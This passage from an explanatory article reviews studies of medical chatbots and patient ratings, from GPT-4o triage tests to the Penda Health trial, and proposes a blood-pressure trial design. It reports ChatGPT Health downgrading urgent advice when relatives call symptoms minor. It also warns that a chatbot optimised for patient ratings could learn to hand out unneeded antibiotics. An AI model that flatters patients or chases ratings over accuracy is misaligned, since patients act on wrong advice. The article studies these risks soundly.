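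The earlier loss occurred partly because participants left out information. One participant with the symptoms of gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which would have pointed to gallstones. In another scenario, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked about that, but Amelung and colleagues rarely saw a model ask such a question in the transcripts they rated.

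The later loss occurred when participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions participants wrote down were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than picking from those suggestions at random. Some participants seem to have judged by tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot that lists three possibilities in clear, friendly language could score well with raters and still leave the patient unable to tell which one is correct.

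In the survey after the task, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had named relevant conditions less often and chosen the right care no more often. Users of the other two models were no more likely than the control group to recommend them. The comparison is rough because the control group was judging technology it had not used for the task, but it does show that people can think well of a chatbot even when they did no better with it.

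Replacing the participants with simulated patients would have hidden the problem. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than people did. These results are a reason for caution about MedPI and other tests that use simulated patients.

The participants were paid £2.25 to play the part of someone with an illness. Real patients might do better because they know their own symptoms and can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover, but they might do worse if they are frightened or in pain.

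### Newer models

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024. Current models would probably ask more questions and give more consistent advice. Systems built to interview patients, such as AMIE, should also miss less information at the start of the conversation.

Tests of newer models have mostly used written cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department, it advised being seen within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice changed were 11.7 times higher when the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (3.7 to 36.6). Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Patients often pass on such remarks, and a doctor would know to discount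 them.

How researchers ask the question can affect such results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with messages like those a patient might write. In one condition, the researchers gave no instructions and let the models answer freely instead of choosing from four levels of urgency. Two language models then sorted the answers into those levels. As the title indicates, the test format contributed to the measured failures, so a poor result from a forced-choice test may not apply to ordinary use.

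Neither evaluation repeats the experiment by Bean and colleagues, because nobody in them had to decide what to tell the chatbot or which of its suggestions to believe. More capable models might have solved the problem of missing information, since they can ask for it, but only a test with people can show whether they now choose better among the suggestions.

### Trust in wrong answers

A patient can fully understand a wrong answer and be worse off for it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) compared ratings of doctors' answers with those of high- and low-accuracy AI answers. Participants couldn't tell which answers came from AI. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' on every measure, including how valid, trustworthy and complete they seemed, though the differences were not significant. Trust ratings from a lay panel therefore do little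 to identify a chatbot that is fluent but wrong. The X-ray answers in the study by Jankowski and colleagues were a milder case of the same problem.

Medical training doesn't always prevent people from accepting a language model's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with help from a language model. Some of the model's answers, and the sources it cited for them, were wrong, which the invitation did not mention. The help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led some of them to accept wrong answers. Patients have less knowledge to check an answer against, so they are probably at least as vulnerable.

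Trust makes people more likely to follow both good and bad advice. Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people and is right in 900 cases. In a plain style, half of them follow the advice, and in a warmer style 80% do:

| | Plain style | Warm style | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow right advice | 450 | 720 | +270 |
| Follow wrong advice | 50 | 80 | +30 |

The warm style helps overall unless the harm from following wrong advice is more than nine times the benefit of following right advice. For questions about colds, it almost certainly helps. For questions about chest pain, the harm to one person who stays at home with a heart attack could outweigh the benefit to nine who avoid a needless trip to hospital. Ratings of warmth are the same in both situations, so a hospital needs to know how accurate the chatbot is on different kinds of questions before it can tell whether more trust helps.

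### The Penda Health study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) measured both expert ratings and patient outcomes in ordinary clinics. Penda Health runs the clinics, which are in Nairobi, Kenya, and staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The study tested AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o and read what the clinician typed into the patient's record. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician could choose to read, and red for a warning that they had to acknowledge.

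The study is relevant here because it shows how much experts' ratings of care can improve without a detectable change in how patients feel. However, the patients never talked to AI Consult, and nobody rated a chatbot's conversation.

Half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had access to AI Consult, and the comparison covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians scored the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on five-point scales, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

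Eight days after the visit, Penda called patients to ask how they were. In the group whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Most people come to such a clinic with problems that nearly everyone recovers from, so there is little room for improvement. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 24,000 patients in each group to confirm a difference of half a percentage point. Korom and colleagues had outcomes for fewer than 8,000 in each, and about 60% of patients didn't respond to the call.

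The physicians' ratings may also overstate the improvement in care. The physicians judged only the notes, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes than those without it, with a median of 600 characters compared with 490. In the notes, a clinician who asks about allergies but doesn't record it looks the same as one who never asked. Some of the fall in errors, especially in history-taking, could come from better record-keeping. Agreement between raters on whether a visit contained an error was also low, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29, despite training and sample notes for every point on the scales.

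In a later analysis, 7.9% of patients who were given inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients stayed away from other clinics when they felt they had got the medicine they needed, whether or not they needed it. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, someone who wants an antibiotic for a cold may go home happier with one than with an explanation of why it won't work. A chatbot trained to maximise patients' ratings could learn to give in to such requests.

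### Trials in which patients used the chatbot

Researchers who test chatbots with patients still measure opinions more often than outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Surgical Care*, a systematic review, found five studies of satisfaction, two of knowledge or understanding, and two of whether patients followed instructions. In four of the studies, 60% to 82% of patients found the chatbot helpful or its information clear.

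Some trials also measure behaviour. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* describes a 2022 study in which people called a chatbot's messages motivating and personal, and pharmacy claims showed that they took their statins more reliably than people receiving usual care. Pharmacy claims are good evidence because they don't depend on self-report. But regular reminders could improve adherence even if nobody liked how they were worded, so the study doesn't show that people's good opinions of the messages were connected to their better adherence.

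*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot. Participants logged their meals every day, talked to the chatbot at least five times a week and completed a weekly questionnaire about their emotions. The language-model features brought no consistent benefit. Technical faults may have contributed to this result. The chatbot temporarily lost access to the food logs, and the researchers had to retrain its counselling model.

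In the largest hospital trial, patients' ratings were a main result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of them talked to a chatbot called PreA for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist, some with help from staff, and PreA then sent the specialist a report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it. Despite the shorter consultations, the patients who had used PreA on their own found it easier to communicate with the specialist (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5) and rated the specialist as more attentive (3.87 against 3.36).

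The patients knew whether they had used PreA, which could have raised the scores they gave. The specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 for helping to coordinate care and the usual reports 1.73, but the usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex. The ratings and the time saved can't show whether patients benefited from a shorter consultation with a better-informed doctor or whether the doctor missed something by hurrying.

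Some ratings depend on the chatbot's user. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in China the same chatbot, P&P Care. Half first had access to short videos on how to use it, such as how to start a conversation. Evaluators who didn't know which group each person was in scored the transcripts for how aware the person was of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

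The participants' own satisfaction ratings hardly changed, averaging 4.13 with the videos and 4.05 without, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the evaluators' awareness scores are right, participants were almost as satisfied with conversations that left them less aware of what they needed. However, the evaluators inferred awareness from the transcripts instead of testing it. The conversations with videos were also about 270 words longer, so the evaluators may again have been rewarding length.

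The evaluators also scored the same chatbot as more empathetic when its users had seen the videos (4.52 against 4.26). People who explain themselves better may get more considerate replies, or a better conversation may make a better overall impression. Either way, an empathy score can depend partly on the patient. This could confound studies that try to predict outcomes from ratings, because articulate patients may get both better conversations and better results.

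**Two sets of ratings for one conversation.** *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The chatbot asks about the patient's situation, explains what to expect, answers questions and draws up topics to raise, in a set order. The control group used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with minimal instructions. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 US adults.

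Of the people who used the structured chatbot, 73.8% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group. Clinicians judged every part of the preparation to be comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured chatbot conversations they reviewed and 50.6% of the control conversations. Patients and clinicians therefore favoured the same chatbot, but across individual conversations, no patient rating correlated significantly with any clinician rating. Tan and colleagues conclude that patients' impressions and clinical quality are independent.

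That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which is as consistent with a moderate correlation as with none. The study tested whether each correlation was above 0.3, so a correlation of 0.2 would have counted as a failure. Most of the clinicians' scores were high, and all the summaries got the top score for safety, which made a correlation impossible to calculate for that item. Only one clinician scored each conversation, and the noise in a single rater's scores could pull a true correlation of 0.5 below the threshold.

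Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen a doctor. Only 59 people reported a visit, 46 from the structured groups and 13 from the control group. The visit matched what the chatbot had led them to expect for 78.3% of those in the structured groups and 69.2% of those in the control group. Given the margin of error on that difference, the structured chatbot could have been anywhere from nearly 20 percentage points worse to more than 35 points better.

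*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a small trial that measured both empathy ratings and symptoms. Forty Afghan women talked for an hour to either GPT-4 or a "supportive listener" chatbot, while others waited. The women rated the chatbot's empathy after the conversation, and completed a standard questionnaire on anxiety and depression beforehand and a week later. The supportive listener received higher empathy ratings, and its users also had a larger fall in symptoms.

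We would expect this pattern if empathy ratings predict outcomes, but it comes from a single comparison of two chatbots, each used by about 20 women. The supportive listener may have helped by getting women to talk about their problems, and its higher empathy rating may have been a side effect. The same women reported both empathy and symptoms, so a woman who felt hopeful could have given favourable answers to both.

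### Designing a direct test

Most of these trials are too small to detect effects of the size that communication has in ordinary medicine. *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*, a trial on kidney stone surgery, had 25 patients in each of three groups. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting the 0.18 that Howick and colleagues found for empathic consultations would take almost 500 patients per group, and the 0.11 that Kelley and colleagues found would take about 1,300.

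In drug research, a surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement, such as cholesterol, that stands in for a slower and more important one, such as heart attacks. Researchers trust a surrogate when drugs that change it more also tend to change the important outcome more. To trust ratings in the same way, they would need to compare many chatbots and find that those with higher ratings tend to produce better patient outcomes. A trial of two chatbots, however large, supplies only one comparison, which could agree with the ratings by chance.

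A suitable trial might recruit people who have just learned that they have high blood pressure, because treatment can lower it within months and a machine can measure it. The researchers could build ten versions of one chatbot with the same medical knowledge. Some would be warmer, some would ask more questions and some would check that the patient had understood. The trial would then go as follows:

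1. Test each patient's health literacy and blood pressure, then assign a version at random.
2. Have patients rate the conversation as soon as it ends, before they know how things will turn out.
3. Have a panel that doesn't know which version produced a transcript score it for communication, and have physicians check it separately for errors.
4. Test what patients understood, for instance by asking what they would do if they missed a dose.
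5. Use pharmacy records to see whether they collected their medicine, and measure their blood pressure again after six months.

*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) shows that the early steps are practical. Participants took a health literacy test, then learned about a hospital discharge note they couldn't see by talking to a human or a chatbot that could. Afterward, they took a comprehension test and rated the conversation. They didn't find out whether they had talked to a human or a chatbot until the experiment was over.

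The analysis should separate comparisons among patients who used the same version from comparisons between versions. Among patients who used the same version, those who gave higher ratings might also have lower blood pressure, but confidence or education could explain both, whatever the chatbot said. Comparing versions avoids this problem because patients were assigned to them at random. If the three versions with the highest ratings also had the best blood pressure results, and the three with the lowest ratings had the worst, a hospital would have some reason to choose a version by its ratings.

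With 300 patients per version, the percentage whose blood pressure was under control would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so modest differences between versions would be hard to detect. The conversation affects patients' understanding more directly, so understanding should differ more between versions and is the more realistic main outcome for a first trial. Noise in the panel's ratings would be less of a problem, because most of it averages out over 300 transcripts if the same raters score every version.

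Researchers could also use the physicians' error checks to study misplaced trust. If patients followed wrong advice more often when they had rated the conversation highly, the researchers could estimate how much this offset the benefit of good communication. For safety, a clinician would have to read each conversation and correct dangerous advice before the patient acted on it, so the trial would have to record what patients intended to do before they received the correction.
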